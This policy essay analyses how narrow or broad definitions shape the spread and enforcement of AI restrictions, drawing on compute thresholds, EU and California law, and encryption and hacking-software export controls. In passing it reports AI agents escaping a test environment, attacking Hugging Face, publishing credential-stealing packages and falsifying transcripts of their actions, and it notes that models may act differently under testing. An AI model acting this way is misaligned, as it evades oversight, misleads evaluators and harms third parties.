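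Suppose ten groups oppose any extension of a rule, and any six of them can block one. If the rule's boundary is clear, all ten object to any proposal to cross it, and the proposal fails. If the boundary is vague, the groups disagree about when the rule has gone too far. Officials then extend the rule in five steps, and two more groups object at each step. Two groups object to the first step and four to the second, so both pass, but six object to the third and block it. If the groups that lose early give up, officials can complete all five steps.

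The threshold of 10^26 operations stands out a little because it is a round number, as 10^25 and 10^27 are, and more because California, New York and Illinois all use it. A legislature that lowered its threshold would have to explain why it was departing from the other states, and companies that had planned around the common figure would object together. So the more states copy a definition, the harder it may be for any of them to widen its own rule deliberately.

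A threshold that everyone defends would not stop restrictions from covering more models as computing gets cheaper, and could even make that growth harder to correct. The threshold has to rise to keep covering only the leading models, but if everyone defends it, raising it is as hard as lowering it. Governments do sometimes agree to narrow restrictions, as they did in 2017 when they revised international controls on hacking software.

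### Which policies attract adopters

A rule that affects few companies meets little opposition, and a government can enforce it with a small staff. On this reasoning, narrower definitions should lead more governments to adopt restrictions. Someone who fears the spread of restrictions might then get a less harmful rule in many more places.

The most direct evidence would compare narrow and broad versions of the same rule, but political scientists have compared policies by other features. In *The Role of Policy Attributes in the Diffusion of Innovations*, Volden and Makse rated 27 criminal justice policies that spread among American states between 1973 and 2002. They used features from a list by the sociologist Everett Rogers, which does not include breadth. Rogers expected people to adopt an innovation more readily if it improves on what they have, fits their existing practice, is simple,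 can be tried out, and has results that others can see. Volden and Makse found that several of these features affected adoption, including a policy's advantage over what it replaced, its complexity, and its compatibility with past practice.

Complexity is the feature closest to narrowness. *Linking policy design and policy diffusion to advance both theories* (2025) examines 84 model laws from the Uniform Law Commission, which drafts legislation for US states to adopt. States were less likely to adopt the more complex laws, and adopted them more slowly, though the strength of the relationship depended on how the researchers measured complexity. *Policy Diffusion Speed*, a replication study using a large database of state policies, found that public attention does less to spread complex policies than simple ones. But the size of this effect varied widely between the datasets in the database,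 so it is a poor basis for predicting how any one law will spread.

These findings favour simple rules, which may be narrow or broad. A ban on all advanced AI development takes one sentence to state. A ban on models that add materially to an attacker's chance of success may cover two models, but it needs a baseline, a set of tests and an agency that can run them. The word "narrow" thus runs together several properties that affect spread in different ways:

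| Restricted category | Sharp boundary | Few similar cases outside it | Simple to copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models trained above 10^26 operations | Yes | No | Yes |
| Models that can help a novice make a nerve agent | Only with an agreed test | Yes | No, since it needs testers |
| Models that pose "serious risks" | No | No | Yes |
| Two models listed by name | Yes | Depends on the models | Yes, but soon out of date |

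None of these categories does well on every measure. The compute threshold is the easiest precise rule to copy, so more countries should adopt it, but they could widen it to cover many similar cases. The nerve-agent rule should widen least, though a small government might find it too hard to administer. Restrictions that many countries adopt and none widens may be rare.

### How twenty jurisdictions define general-purpose AI

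*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) gives the best view of what governments outside the United States and China have chosen. It defines a middle power as a jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer but matters as a market or a regulator, and its sample includes Japan, Britain, Brazil, Kenya and the European Union. The researchers read laws, guidance, strategies and bills published by 30 July 2026, and found 101 documents that dealt with general-purpose AI or its particular risks.

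Seventeen of the twenty jurisdictions had defined general-purpose AI or a type of it, such as generative AI. Fifteen of those did so by describing it in writing, naming the kind of content a model produces, or both. Only the EU and South Korea also set a numerical threshold and let officials designate models.

Schwab and colleagues argue that numerical thresholds help countries align their rules, whereas alignment on a vague definition "has no target". If one government's threshold is 10^25 and another's is 10^26, they can negotiate a common figure, and a developer can check its model against either. Two governments that both cover models able to do "a wide range of tasks" may apply those words to different models without noticing that they disagree.

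The argument seems right about what is possible, but the two jurisdictions with numerical thresholds have not aligned them. Korea's threshold of 10^26 operations is ten times the EU's, and Korea also requires a model to meet a state-of-the-art test and a severity test. Even if Korea adopted the EU's figure, the categories would differ because Korea's other two tests would still apply.

Descriptions also have more adopters, by fifteen to two. This is weak evidence that they spread better, because most of them appear where their wording has few consequences. Only five of the twenty binding instruments in the sample contain a definition. A ministry can put a loose description into a strategy paper without deciding whom it covers or risking a court case over it.

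The EU's AI Act allows a comparison within a single law, because it contains both a broad category and a narrow one. The broad category covers systems classified as high-risk because of what people use them for, and the narrow one covers general-purpose models classified as posing systemic risk. Outside Korea, governments in the sample that wrote rules on testing AI adopted the high-risk category, and none of them adopted the general-purpose category by name. The broad category spread further even though it covers far more products. The EU's prestige and market size can't explain the difference, since both categories came from the same law. The most likely reason is that these countries have banks, hospitals and employers that use AI but no frontier developers, so a rule for frontier models would apply to no one there.

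Broad laws with binding duties have fared worse. Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria all drafted bills covering AI across the economy and imposing mandatory duties on the companies that provide it, and none had passed by the end of July. Brazil's had been before its legislature for more than three years. Meanwhile, Brazil put three narrower binding instruments into force, dealing with crime, the courts and elections. At least two of these did not need a vote in the legislature, because they are resolutions from the bodies that run Brazil's courts and elections. Comparing measures within one country removes differences between countries as an explanation, but the narrower rules may have succeeded more because of how they were adopted than because of their scope.

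Schwab and colleagues also counted 127 prohibitions. Ninety forbid a use of AI, 24 forbid a capability and 13 forbid an outcome. About half of the prohibitions on uses are in binding law, compared with a fifth of those on capabilities, and none of the 127 sets a level of capability at which it takes effect. The sample contains one prohibition on help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and none on offensive cyber abilities, both of which are on a list of dangers that campaigners want governments to ban outright.

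So hardly any of these countries have adopted the kind of restriction that should grow least, one tied to a single rare danger. According to the study, this is because prohibitions cluster where an older body of law, such as criminal law or online safety rules, could already accommodate them. This agrees with the finding on compatibility with past practice. However, the count excludes defence and national security, where a government might well put a rule about weapons, and the sample, which was chosen for its range, does not represent the world.

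### What later adopters change

A count of adopters also doesn't show what each one adopts. Researchers use the term "reinvention" for the changes a government makes to a policy it borrows. *Replication of central policy or local innovation*, a study of sports policies for older people in Chinese provinces, stresses that the timing and content of an adoption are separate phenomena. If later adopters tend to broaden what they copy, a narrow first law protects against broad restrictions only temporarily, because the tenth country's version may cover far more than the first's.

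Glick and Hays studied reinvention in 1991, and *Influences on Reinvention during the Diffusion of Innovations* (Hays 1996) examined how controversy shapes the changes that American states make to the policies they adopt. An AI disclosure law that companies tolerate may well change differently as it spreads than a ban that they fight, so evidence about disclosure laws may not apply to bans.

Some governments copy laws almost unchanged. In the 1930s, seventeen American states copied a price-control law from Arkansas verbatim or nearly so, and Arkansas had taken its text from a druggists' trade association. Copying of this kind would preserve the first law's definition, whether narrow or broad.

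Illinois made the duties in frontier AI law heavier by adding an audit, and New York made its own act lighter. Both used California's threshold for a frontier model, so these changes did not alter the restricted category. Korea, which legislated after the EU, chose a higher threshold than the EU's and added conditions. Michigan's pending bill would broaden the category by setting cost thresholds low enough to cover cheaper models.

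This small record doesn't show that definitions generally broaden over time. It also covers a very short period, with only ten months between the California and Illinois laws, and a legislature that wants to widen a category will probably wait for an incident that the existing one failed to cover.

### SB 1047 and its successor

California's experience fits the view that narrow rules spread, although the law that passed there was narrower mainly in what it required. SB 1047 failed in 2024. SB 53, which a legislative analysis called much narrower, passed a year later, and New York and Illinois then used its definitions. SB 53 dropped SB 1047's ban on risky releases, its shutdown duty and its audit requirement.

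SB 53 changed the category of covered models much less. Its definition of a frontier model is, if anything, slightly broader than SB 1047's because it has no cost test, although most of its duties fall only on developers with high revenue. Governor Newsom had objected in his veto message that SB 1047 dealt only with the largest and most expensive models. A veto message may not give a governor's real reasons, but if this one did, SB 1047's narrow scope counted against it.

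Several other explanations fit at least as well:

- **Lighter duties.** A developer can comply with SB 53 mostly by publishing what it does and reporting what goes wrong. SB 1047 could have stopped it from selling a product.
- **Company support.** Industry could accept the final text of SB 53, and the leading developers already published safety frameworks. Companies may have dropped their resistance because the duties were light, in which case this is part of the same explanation.
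- **Preparation.** Newsom commissioned a report from outside experts after his veto, which gave him a basis for signing the next bill.
- **Federal pressure.** By 2025 Congress had considered blocking state AI laws, and states had a reason to keep their own modest and alike.

Of these, lighter duties seem the most important. The first version of New York's act took the same approach as SB 1047 to both compute and dangerous releases, and legislators eventually removed the power to stop a release. They would have had little reason to do that if the number of covered models had been the main obstacle.

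The June 2026 order on Anthropic's two models also suggests that narrower definitions spread less, but it is only one case. The order covered about as narrow a set of models as a restriction can, and its effect was extremely heavy. No other government is known to have copied it, though few have a frontier developer to restrict.

### How to separate scope from burden

California's two bills differ in scope and burden together, so comparing them cannot show how much each contributed. Suppose the true chances that a state adopts a frontier AI bill within five years were as follows (the numbers are invented):

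| | Light duties | Heavy duties |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow category | 40% | 12% |
| Broad category | 34% | 10% |

Nearly all of the 30-percentage-point difference between the narrow, light bill and the broad, heavy one comes from the burden. Narrowing the category adds only six points when duties are light and two when they are heavy. Someone who compared only those two bills might credit the difference to narrowness. A researcher can separate the two effects only by observing all four kinds of bill, or at least two that differ in only one respect.

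Researchers could use amendments to measure how a definition's scope affects support for a bill. Legislatures sometimes change a bill's threshold without changing its duties, and researchers could compare votes or companies' public positions before and after. They could also compare states that propose the same duties for different sets of models. Without waiting for such cases, they could send legislators descriptions of hypothetical bills, randomly varying the number of covered models and the weight of the duties, and ask which bills the legislators would support. This would isolate the effect of scope on legislators' stated support, though legislators may vote differently after being lobbied.

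Whether rules expand after they pass needs a separate test, since support for a new bill doesn't show what happens to it later. Over several years, the researcher would follow rules that impose similar duties on narrower and broader categories of models, counting the amendments that widen each category and the models that enter it without an amendment. This comparison could still mislead, since legislators often write a narrow definition because opposition is strong, and the same opponents will fight any later extension. The narrow rules would then expand more slowly than the broad ones even if their wording made no difference.

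## Whether narrower definitions are harder to enforce

A restriction tied to one rare danger may be less likely to spread than a broad one, but it only works if a regulator can enforce it. The regulator has to learn which models the rule covers, prove it if a developer disagrees, and act before someone uses a dangerous model to do harm. A narrow rule can make all of this harder, because officials can observe a company's data centres and accounts more easily than its models' capabilities.

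The European Commission's AI Office gained powers over general-purpose models only on 2 August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates its first formal requests for information to 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August. Some requests concerned safety, security and independent testing. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Anyone can see that a summary is missing, but the Office may have to evaluate a model itself to find out whether the model can carry out a cyberattack. It can do so if a company's answers are insufficient.

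### Rules and standards

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes rules, whose content is set before anyone acts, from standards, whose content is set afterwards. A speed limit of 65 miles an hour is a rule. A requirement to drive carefully is a standard, because a court decides after the fact whether a driver was careful. Rules usually cost more to write, and standards cost more to interpret and apply.

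Suppose, using invented figures, that a rule about AI models costs $20 million to write and $100,000 to apply to each model. A standard costs $1 million to write and $2 million to apply to each model, mostly for experts and lawyers. The total cost is the same for ten models, but for 200 models the rule costs $40 million and the standard $401 million. A very narrow restriction may apply to fewer than ten models, in which case judging each one individually under a standard could be cheaper.

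But Kaplow also argues that people are more likely to follow the law when they can find out cheaply, before they act, how it applies to them. This matters a great deal to a developer about to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training. If officials decide only afterwards whether the model was too dangerous, the developer may take a risk that the law was meant to prevent, or abandon a model that the law would have permitted.

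Kaplow separates how detailed a law is from when officials decide what it requires, so a narrow ban can be either a rule or a standard. A ban on models that help a novice make a nerve agent is a standard if officials decide case by case what counts as help, and a rule if they first publish a test and a pass mark. Narrowing the category with a published test moves much of the cost to the beginning, because someone has to build the test. The classified cyberattack benchmark in President Trump's order of June 2026 only partly works like a rule. The government pays to write it in advance, but a developer that cannot read it gets little of the advance notice that makes rules useful.

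When the definition of a reportable incident is unclear, developers may leave serious incidents unreported. In July 2026, about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment, and some 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI told the AI Office about this. It did not report an earlier incident, in May, in which its agents flooded a software registry with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* suggests that legal uncertainty may be part of the reason. The Act's definition of a serious incident includes "serious harm to property", which seems to mean physical property. The Commission's guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches, but they don't bind companies or courts.

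California's SB 53 has a similar problem. If a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, the developer must report it only if the behaviour shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. LawAI argues that no developer can judge this with confidence, and recommends a list of observable events instead, such as the theft of unreleased weights or a cyberattack that a model carries out on its own. The SB 53 rule covers disclosure, but a restriction with the same vagueness would leave developers unsure whether they may release a model.

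### What officials would have to prove

The draft of the California report suggested judging a threshold by how early officials can determine it, how well they can measure it, and whether outsiders can verify it. The final report, by Bommasani and colleagues, describes a useful threshold as a compromise between what ought to attract scrutiny and what someone can measure in practice. The main definitions make that compromise in different places:

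| Definition | What officials must show | Earliest evidence | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Total operations used in training | Before training, from the developer's plans | The figures come from the developer |
| Capability | A test result above a fixed level | During or after training | Access to the model, and disputes over the test |
| Developer size | Spending or revenue | At any time, from accounts | No information about a particular model |
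| Intent or use | What someone did or planned to do | Usually after the act | The evidence is in private messages and usage records |

Compute is easier to measure than capability, but even precise figures can be hard to verify. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the European Union, Britain and Biden's former order all relied on developers' own figures, with no independent technical way to check that a total was accurate or that a developer had disclosed every relevant training run. For example, according to LawAI, public data do not show whether the internal model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack had passed 10^26 operations, so outsiders cannot tell whether it was a frontier model under California's law.

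To prove that a model has a capability, a tester needs access to the model. Britain's AI Security Institute gets access by agreement, which a developer could refuse. Even when a tester has access, the developer may say the test measured the wrong thing. A threshold based on company size avoids most of these problems because companies already keep audited accounts, but it only identifies which companies to regulate.

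An intent test would depend on whether the developer meant the model to do harm, and a use test on whether someone used it to do harm. Few developers intend harm, so a ban based on their intent would miss most dangerous general-purpose models. A ban on harmful use can be very narrow, but the evidence usually appears only after the harm has begun, unless the provider monitors how customers use the model. That monitoring affects every customer, so even a very narrow ban can be intrusive to enforce.

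### A screening example

Suppose ten of 200 models are dangerous, and a test detects 90 per cent of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the safe ones. A regulator that tests every model will, on average, flag nine dangerous models and 9.5 safe ones (5 per cent of 190). More than half of the flagged models are safe, although the test looks accurate, because safe models far outnumber dangerous ones.

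Suppose the regulator first applies a compute filter, which selects 60 models, including nine of the ten dangerous ones. Testing only those 60 catches, on average, 8.1 dangerous models (9 × 0.9) and flags about 2.6 safe ones (51 × 0.05). The regulator could also skip the tests and restrict all 60.

| Policy | Tests | Dangerous models restricted | Safe models restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict everything above the compute filter | 0 | 9 | 51 |
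| Test all 200 | 200 | 9 | 9.5 |
| Test only those above the filter | 60 | 8.1 | 2.6 |

Compared with the blanket restriction, the filter and test together free about 48 safe models, but they require 60 tests and let through nearly one more dangerous model. Whether the narrower rule is worthwhile depends on how much harm one dangerous model does.

Compared with testing everything, the filter saves 140 tests and about seven false alarms, but it again misses 0.9 more dangerous models on average. If a test costs $1 million and a wrongly restricted model costs $10 million, the filter saves about $210 million, or $233 million for each extra dangerous model that gets through. If a dangerous model has a one-in-four chance of causing $1 billion of damage, the expected damage is $250 million, so the regulator should test all 200. If the chance is one in ten, the expected damage is $100 million, so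 the regulator should use the filter. *Frontier AI Auditing* makes the same point in general terms, noting that people differ in how willing they are to accept unnecessary scrutiny or missed dangers.

An agency often can't test every model. If it has staff for only 60 tests a year, choosing 60 of the 200 models at random would catch 2.7 dangerous ones on average, a third as many as the filter does. This is probably the more realistic comparison for a body as short of money as CAISI, the American government's testing centre.

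The result also depends on the filter staying accurate. If better training methods put two more of the dangerous models below the threshold, the filter selects only seven and the tests catch 6.3. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) warns that this can happen when a model trained on specialised data is dangerous in one field despite poor scores on general benchmarks.

### How dangerous models end up outside the category

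Companies can redesign a product to stay just outside a restriction. Chipmakers did this under the 2022 American export rules, and drug makers have done it with lists of banned molecules. There is less evidence that AI developers have deliberately stayed below a compute threshold, but that doesn't show much, because no government can independently check how much compute they use.

A developer may also end up below the threshold without trying to evade it. LawAI expects that models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations will soon be more capable than today's best models. Small changes at the boundary matter less for a broad rule, because most models just outside it are far from dangerous. If a narrow rule's boundary is close to the point where models become dangerous, a model just outside it may be nearly as harmful as one the rule covers.

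A model can gain abilities after it has been tested if someone fine-tunes it, connects it to other software or gives it more computation while it answers. *Beyond Training* (2026) therefore treats compute thresholds as a useful first screen that cannot govern what happens after training ends.

Officials could test a model again whenever it changes, but they would need to know which changes matter. A report for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, suggests two ways to decide when a modified model should count as a new one. One is to compare the two versions' abilities or their answers to individual questions. The other is to use a substitute measure, such as the amount of computation and data used in fine-tuning. Both would need a threshold that is hard to set, according to the report.

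The size of a modification can be a poor guide to how much danger it adds. Suppose two modified models each take the same 1,000-question test as the original. One gives different answers to 300 questions, all about history, and the other to 30, all about pathogens. Counting changed answers would single out the history model, although the pathogen model is the greater concern. The amount of computation can mislead too, because a little fine-tuning on a dangerous subject may add more danger than a lot on a harmless one.

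When DeepSeek released R1, it also published six smaller models that it had trained on R1's output. A regulator that restricts only the large model may leave the smaller ones on the market.

New York's first frontier AI bill expressly covered smaller copies of frontier models, but the Californian definition that replaced the bill's own does not mention them. *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report* (Weil, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) suggests that whether a rule covers these copies should depend on the duty it imposes. Officials don't need separate paperwork for every similar model, so a reporting rule can treat a family of models as one. A rule meant to prevent a particular danger may have to cover the smaller copies too in order to be effective.

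**Tests can underestimate a model.** Testers may lack time or skill, or the model may behave differently when it is being tested. In the Hugging Face incident, some of the agents falsified the transcripts of their own actions, which evaluators rely on to learn what a model did. The incident shows that transcripts can mislead testers, but not that models routinely hide their abilities from them.

The developer may also prefer not to know how risky its models are. California lets large developers choose how to assess the risks from their internal use of models, so a developer can limit what the state learns by assessing those risks less thoroughly, as LawAI points out. The EU's code of practice asks for more. It expects developers to report results for a "fully elicited" model, meaning one that testers have tried to get to do everything it can.

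A capability threshold depends heavily on this effort. In the screening example, if the test detected only 60 per cent of dangerous models, the regulator would catch 5.4 of the nine above the filter instead of 8.1. It would still wrongly flag about 2.6 safe ones, so developers would complain about as much as before, and the regulator might not notice that the test had become worse.

### The pull towards a broader test

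Hoefer argues that these practical difficulties favour broad restrictions. To apply an incremental-risk test, officials need to know what adversaries can currently do with every other available tool, including foreign ones. He calls a capability-presence test "far easier to administer" and expects agencies to lean towards it for that reason, whether or not it is the better policy.

If a new model has 20 rivals, an agency using a capability-presence test examines only the new model. Under an incremental-risk test, it may have to examine all 21 and repeat the comparison as the rivals improve. Even a well-meaning official with a small staff and an urgent report to handle would be tempted by the shorter task.

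The temptation depends partly on how legislators write the test. If they set the baseline at what people could do without AI, for example, officials can measure it once and use it for every model. Legislators can also require the developer to prove that others already offer the same ability. Anthropic ran comparisons of this kind in June, but only after the order had taken its models offline. Officials would still have to check the developer's work, but that takes less effort than doing it all themselves.

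A test that is easy to apply can create more work later. Suppose 40 models have a sensitive ability and four of them add something new. It takes one staff-month per model to establish that the ability is present and six to establish whether the model adds anything new. Supervising each restricted model takes another six staff-months a year. The capability-presence test restricts all 40 models, so it needs 40 + 240 = 280 staff-months in the first year. The incremental-risk test restricts only four, so it needs 240 + 24 = 264. The broader test takes much less staff time to apply, which may be what an agency notices first, but slightly more overall.

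Hoefer wrote three days after the June order, so his claim is a prediction. The AI Office's requests for missing training summaries loosely fit it, because they concern a duty that is easy to check. But the Office also asked about safety and security from the start, and no other published American order yet shows the drift he expected. The mechanism is plausible, but there is little evidence so far of its strength.

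### How a narrow category can help

A narrow rule lets a small agency concentrate on a few developers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that only a few companies can do frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year. If five companies each did two, a regulator would have ten runs a year to follow. The paper assumes that the compute threshold will rise over time to keep the number small. Under a fixed threshold, the rule would gradually cover more runs, and the agency would lose this advantage.

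A narrow category gives clear notice only if developers can tell what falls inside it. In June, Anthropic could not tell which users were covered because it had no way to screen them by nationality. A company that knows which models, users and actions the rule covers has less reason to withdraw anything else.

Courts may also be more willing to uphold a specific restriction. Mark and Scher (2025), who favour restricting dangerous models, argue in *Governing AI R&D* that specificity will determine whether American courts strike down approval schemes and controls on research. They think courts would probably let the government require approval before a model is released. Secrecy orders on research would face a much stricter test, because the government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. Evidence about a particular weapon would meet that test more easily than a general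 fear of advanced AI.

But a specific rule can still be broad, like a ban on every model above 10^26 operations. It also needs a legal basis, and Mark and Scher expect that Congress would have to pass new legislation before an agency could run an approval scheme. They also warn that ordinary agency procedure may be too slow for AI. This is especially a problem for a narrow technical rule that needs frequent revision, since the agency might still be consulting on one version when developers release models that make it obsolete.

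Developers' cooperation is harder to attribute to how broad a rule is. A developer has less to lose by reporting a dangerous ability if it expects the report to affect one model rather than lead to a ban on everything it sells. But how regulators treat developers that report probably matters at least as much. The Commission promises "increased trust" to companies that sign its code, and LawAI suggests protecting companies from sanctions for incidents they report, as regulators do in aviation.

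### Combining a filter, tests and designation

With a compute filter followed by capability tests, developers also know before training that they will face a test. For the test, *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) proposes combining scores from many general benchmarks into a simpler measure of capability and setting a threshold on that measure. This suits the EU's definition, which compares a model with the most advanced ones. It is less suitable for a restriction on one weapon, because a specialised model can be dangerous without being good at everything else.

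A separate report for the Joint Research Centre recommends two triggers, one based on capability and the other on safety benchmarks. Using both, officials could assess potential harm more fully than with capability alone, but the report says the available safety benchmarks are still in development. They may not yet be reliable enough for deciding whether a company can sell a model.

Neither design identifies a dangerous model that the compute filter has excluded. The EU has a separate procedure for this, described in the European Commission's *Article 52*. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the Act's test for high-impact capabilities, or of learning that it will. A developer that claims an exception must supply the evidence. The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific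 panel, using the criteria in *Annex XIII* of the Act.

In Kaplow's terms, this combines a rule for ordinary cases with a standard for exceptions. In the screening example, suppose alerts lead officials to test the one dangerous model below the filter half the time. They would catch 0.45 more dangerous models on average (0.5 × 0.9), raising the total from 8.1 to 8.55. Developers of the other models below the filter would be somewhat less certain of their position, because officials might designate those models too.

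LawAI recommends that California require frontier developers to report incidents involving any of their foundation models, including small and unreleased ones. These reports would alert officials to incidents involving models that the filter had missed, but they would not help with a small company that has no frontier model and therefore no duty to report.

Designation also makes it easier for a restriction to grow. The Commission can amend the criteria in Annex XIII without a new law, so it could use the same power to add a dangerous model or to widen the category. It has to publish a list of the models it classifies, which at least makes growth visible. Weil and colleagues suggest another safeguard, an exemption for models that have been in use for months without materially adding to a particular risk. This would help remove safe models that a test had wrongly flagged.

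In the EU, the developer of a designated model can request reassessment after six months, but only with new and detailed reasons. That wait is tolerable when designation requires the developer to assess and reduce risk, as it does there. If designation took the model off the market, the developer would need a much faster way to challenge the decision, because six months could be a large part of the model's commercial life.

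## What happened with encryption, hacking software and synthetic drugs

Restrictions on frontier AI are too new to show how a definition changes over ten or twenty years. Governments have restricted encryption, hacking software and synthetic drugs for much longer, and have changed how they define each restricted category. Those changes give some evidence of the effects of narrower and broader definitions.

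### Encryption and key length

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. A key is a string of bits, which are ones and zeros. A key of n bits has 2^n possible values, so each extra bit doubles the time it takes to try them all. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 × 10^12 possible values and a 56-bit key has about 7.2 × 10^16. At a million guesses a second, trying every 40-bit key takes about 13 days, and trying every 56-bit key takes about 2,300 years.

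In the early 1990s the American government treated strong encryption as a munition. It readily allowed exports of mass-market software only if the keys were no longer than 40 bits. Like a compute threshold, this limit was easy to check, but it came to restrict ordinary products as computers got faster, because customers needed longer keys for the same protection. By July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had built a machine for about $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in less than three days.

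The government loosened the limit in stages, at first with conditions. A December 1996 rule (Federal Register, 1996) let companies export 56-bit products if they committed to build or market "recoverable" encryption, which lets the authorities obtain a key. Officials had restricted exports to keep strong encryption from foreign adversaries, and were now using the restriction to influence product design. Similarly, the Commerce Department lifted its controls on Fable 5 in June 2026 after Anthropic had made security commitments. In September 1998 the Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items* (1998) allowed keys of any length for banks in specified countries, without requiring key recovery.

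Other governments already had their own controls, many dating from the Cold War. They coordinated these through the Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary agreement whose members negotiate a common list of sensitive goods and then write it into national law. According to Global Affairs Canada's *Notice to Exporters*, the list had covered cryptographic products of any key length unless an exemption applied. In December 1998 the 33 members removed controls on products with keys of up to 56 bits. They also began to control mass-market products with keys longer than 64 bits, many of which had been exempt.

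The same agreement could therefore be read as loosening or tightening controls, depending on the product. The German announcement, *German Government Declares Victory over US at Wassenaar* (1998), called it a relaxation and welcomed the fact that members had not agreed to key recovery. Electronic Frontiers Australia, a campaign group, complained that the agreement extended controls to mass-market tools. Other governments had accepted a numerical limit, which was easy to write into their own rules, but not the American condition about product design.

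The agreement also changed national rules. In a September 1998 inventory, the OECD found that many member countries were reviewing their encryption controls, and it expected the Wassenaar talks to lead to a substantial number of changes. Bans on the domestic use of encryption spread much less. The Global Internet Liberty Campaign's *Cryptography and Liberty 1999* (1999) found strong domestic controls in only a small number of countries, mostly ones with little respect for human rights.

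The Wassenaar list exempted software in the public domain. Electronic Frontiers Australia thought the exemption covered at least the free version of PGP, an encryption program that the American programmer Phil Zimmermann had released in 1991. The American government investigated Zimmermann for exporting munitions, but by the time it closed the case without charging him, anyone abroad could copy the program. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 left a similar gap by controlling the weights of closed models but not open ones.

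Programmers also challenged the American rules in court. Daniel Bernstein, who had written an encryption program as a graduate student, argued that source code is speech and that the government could not require a licence to publish it. A federal appeals panel agreed in May 1999, partly because the rules gave officials almost unlimited discretion. The full court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before the rehearing. In April 2000, in a case brought by the law professor Peter Junger, another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code, but it did not decide whether the export rules were lawful. The 1999 panel's objection to open-ended discretion would apply fairly well to Commerce Secretary Lutnick's June letter. But a company that lets customers use a model on its own servers isn't publishing the model's code, so a court might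 not treat a restriction on access as a restriction on speech.

In January 2000 the government gave up most of its control over encryption exports. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Administration Implements Updated Encryption Export Policy* (2000) allowed companies to export products of any key length to non-government customers outside a few embargoed countries, after a technical review. In June 2002 the Bureau of Industry and Security extended the simpler mass-market procedure to products with keys above 64 bits, but still required exporters to submit them for review. By then, most encryption products needed a government review but no longer needed a license.

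By then American officials were refusing few applications to export encryption. Of the 1,749 they dealt with in the 1999 fiscal year, they approved 1,517, returned 212 without a decision and denied 20, or about 1 per cent. Some companies probably didn't apply because they expected a refusal, so the figure understates what the rules prevented. But foreigners could get strong encryption elsewhere, so the control the government gave up by narrowing the category was already failing.

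Solicitors Journal (2026) compares this history with the June 2026 shutdown and notes two differences. Companies provide their most capable closed models as a service, so they can cut off a customer, whereas nobody could withdraw a copy of PGP. Frontier models also usually need a data centre to run, so a thief would need the resources of a large company or a state to use one.

But states are among the adversaries that governments worry about most, and open models often match closed ones several months later. If an open model catches up after nine months, restricting the closed model can keep its abilities from an adversary for at most nine months, however well the government enforces the restriction. That may be long enough to fix the software flaws the model has found, but keeping the restriction after the open model catches up would harm domestic companies without protecting anyone, as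 the encryption rules eventually did.

### Hacking software

In December 2013 the Wassenaar members added controls related to "intrusion software". They were worried about companies that sold spyware, such as FinFisher, to governments that used it against dissidents. The definition has two parts, and a third step determines what an exporter needs a licence for:

1. Someone must have specially designed or modified the software to avoid detection by monitoring tools, or to defeat a device's protective measures.
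2. The software must also extract or alter data, or change the normal path of a program so that it runs instructions from outside.
3. The licence requirement doesn't apply to the intrusion software itself. It applies to systems and programs that create, deliver, operate or communicate with it, and to the technology for developing it.

The third step meant that someone with an infected laptop could cross a border without a licence. But it also covered much of the work of protecting computers. Suppose a researcher in Toronto finds a flaw in a German company's software and writes a short program to prove it. The program has to get past a protective measure and run outside instructions, so it meets both parts of the definition. An explanation of how to build the program could count as technology for developing intrusion software, and sending it to Germany would be an export. The rules exempted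 published information, but a responsible researcher doesn't publish a flaw until the company has fixed it.

Security products can meet the definition too. According to Lawfare's *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools*, companies such as Symantec and FireEye objected that the definition covered legitimate tools that "hook" into a system to modify its code. Just Security doubted that countries could write rules that covered FinFisher but not vulnerability information or self-updating programs. The main difference between spyware and a tester's tool is often whether the computer's owner has agreed to its use, but the definition described only what the software does.

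The EU applied the new controls from the end of 2014. In May 2015 the US Commerce Department proposed a version that would have required a licence for every destination except Canada, with a presumption of refusal for some tools that exploit unknown flaws. Davis Wright Tremaine (2015) reports that security experts feared the vague definition would stifle international research. After receiving many comments, the department withdrew the draft.

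Withdrawing the draft did not change the international text, which could be revised only if all the members agreed. American negotiators tried to revise it in December 2016 and mostly failed. They succeeded a year later, with help from two outside technical experts who had joined the working group in June 2016. One of the experts describes the revision in The Hill's *Serious progress made on the Wassenaar Arrangement for global cybersecurity*. Correcting the definition, which the members had adopted together, took four years. Governments that copy an early definition of a dangerous AI model through an international agreement may find its mistakes equally slow to fix.

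The 2017 text exempts technology that people exchange to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to cyber incidents. CyberScoop quotes the White House's cybersecurity coordinator welcoming the change. Virus Bulletin's *Vulnerability disclosure and botnet takedown not to be hindered by Wassenaar Arrangement* (2017) describes an earlier concern about researchers who share the tools criminals use to control botnets (networks of hijacked computers). The exemption depends on why people share something, because no technical description had separated attack from defence. A rule about AI models that find software flaws might need a similar exemption, such as one for foreign government testers.

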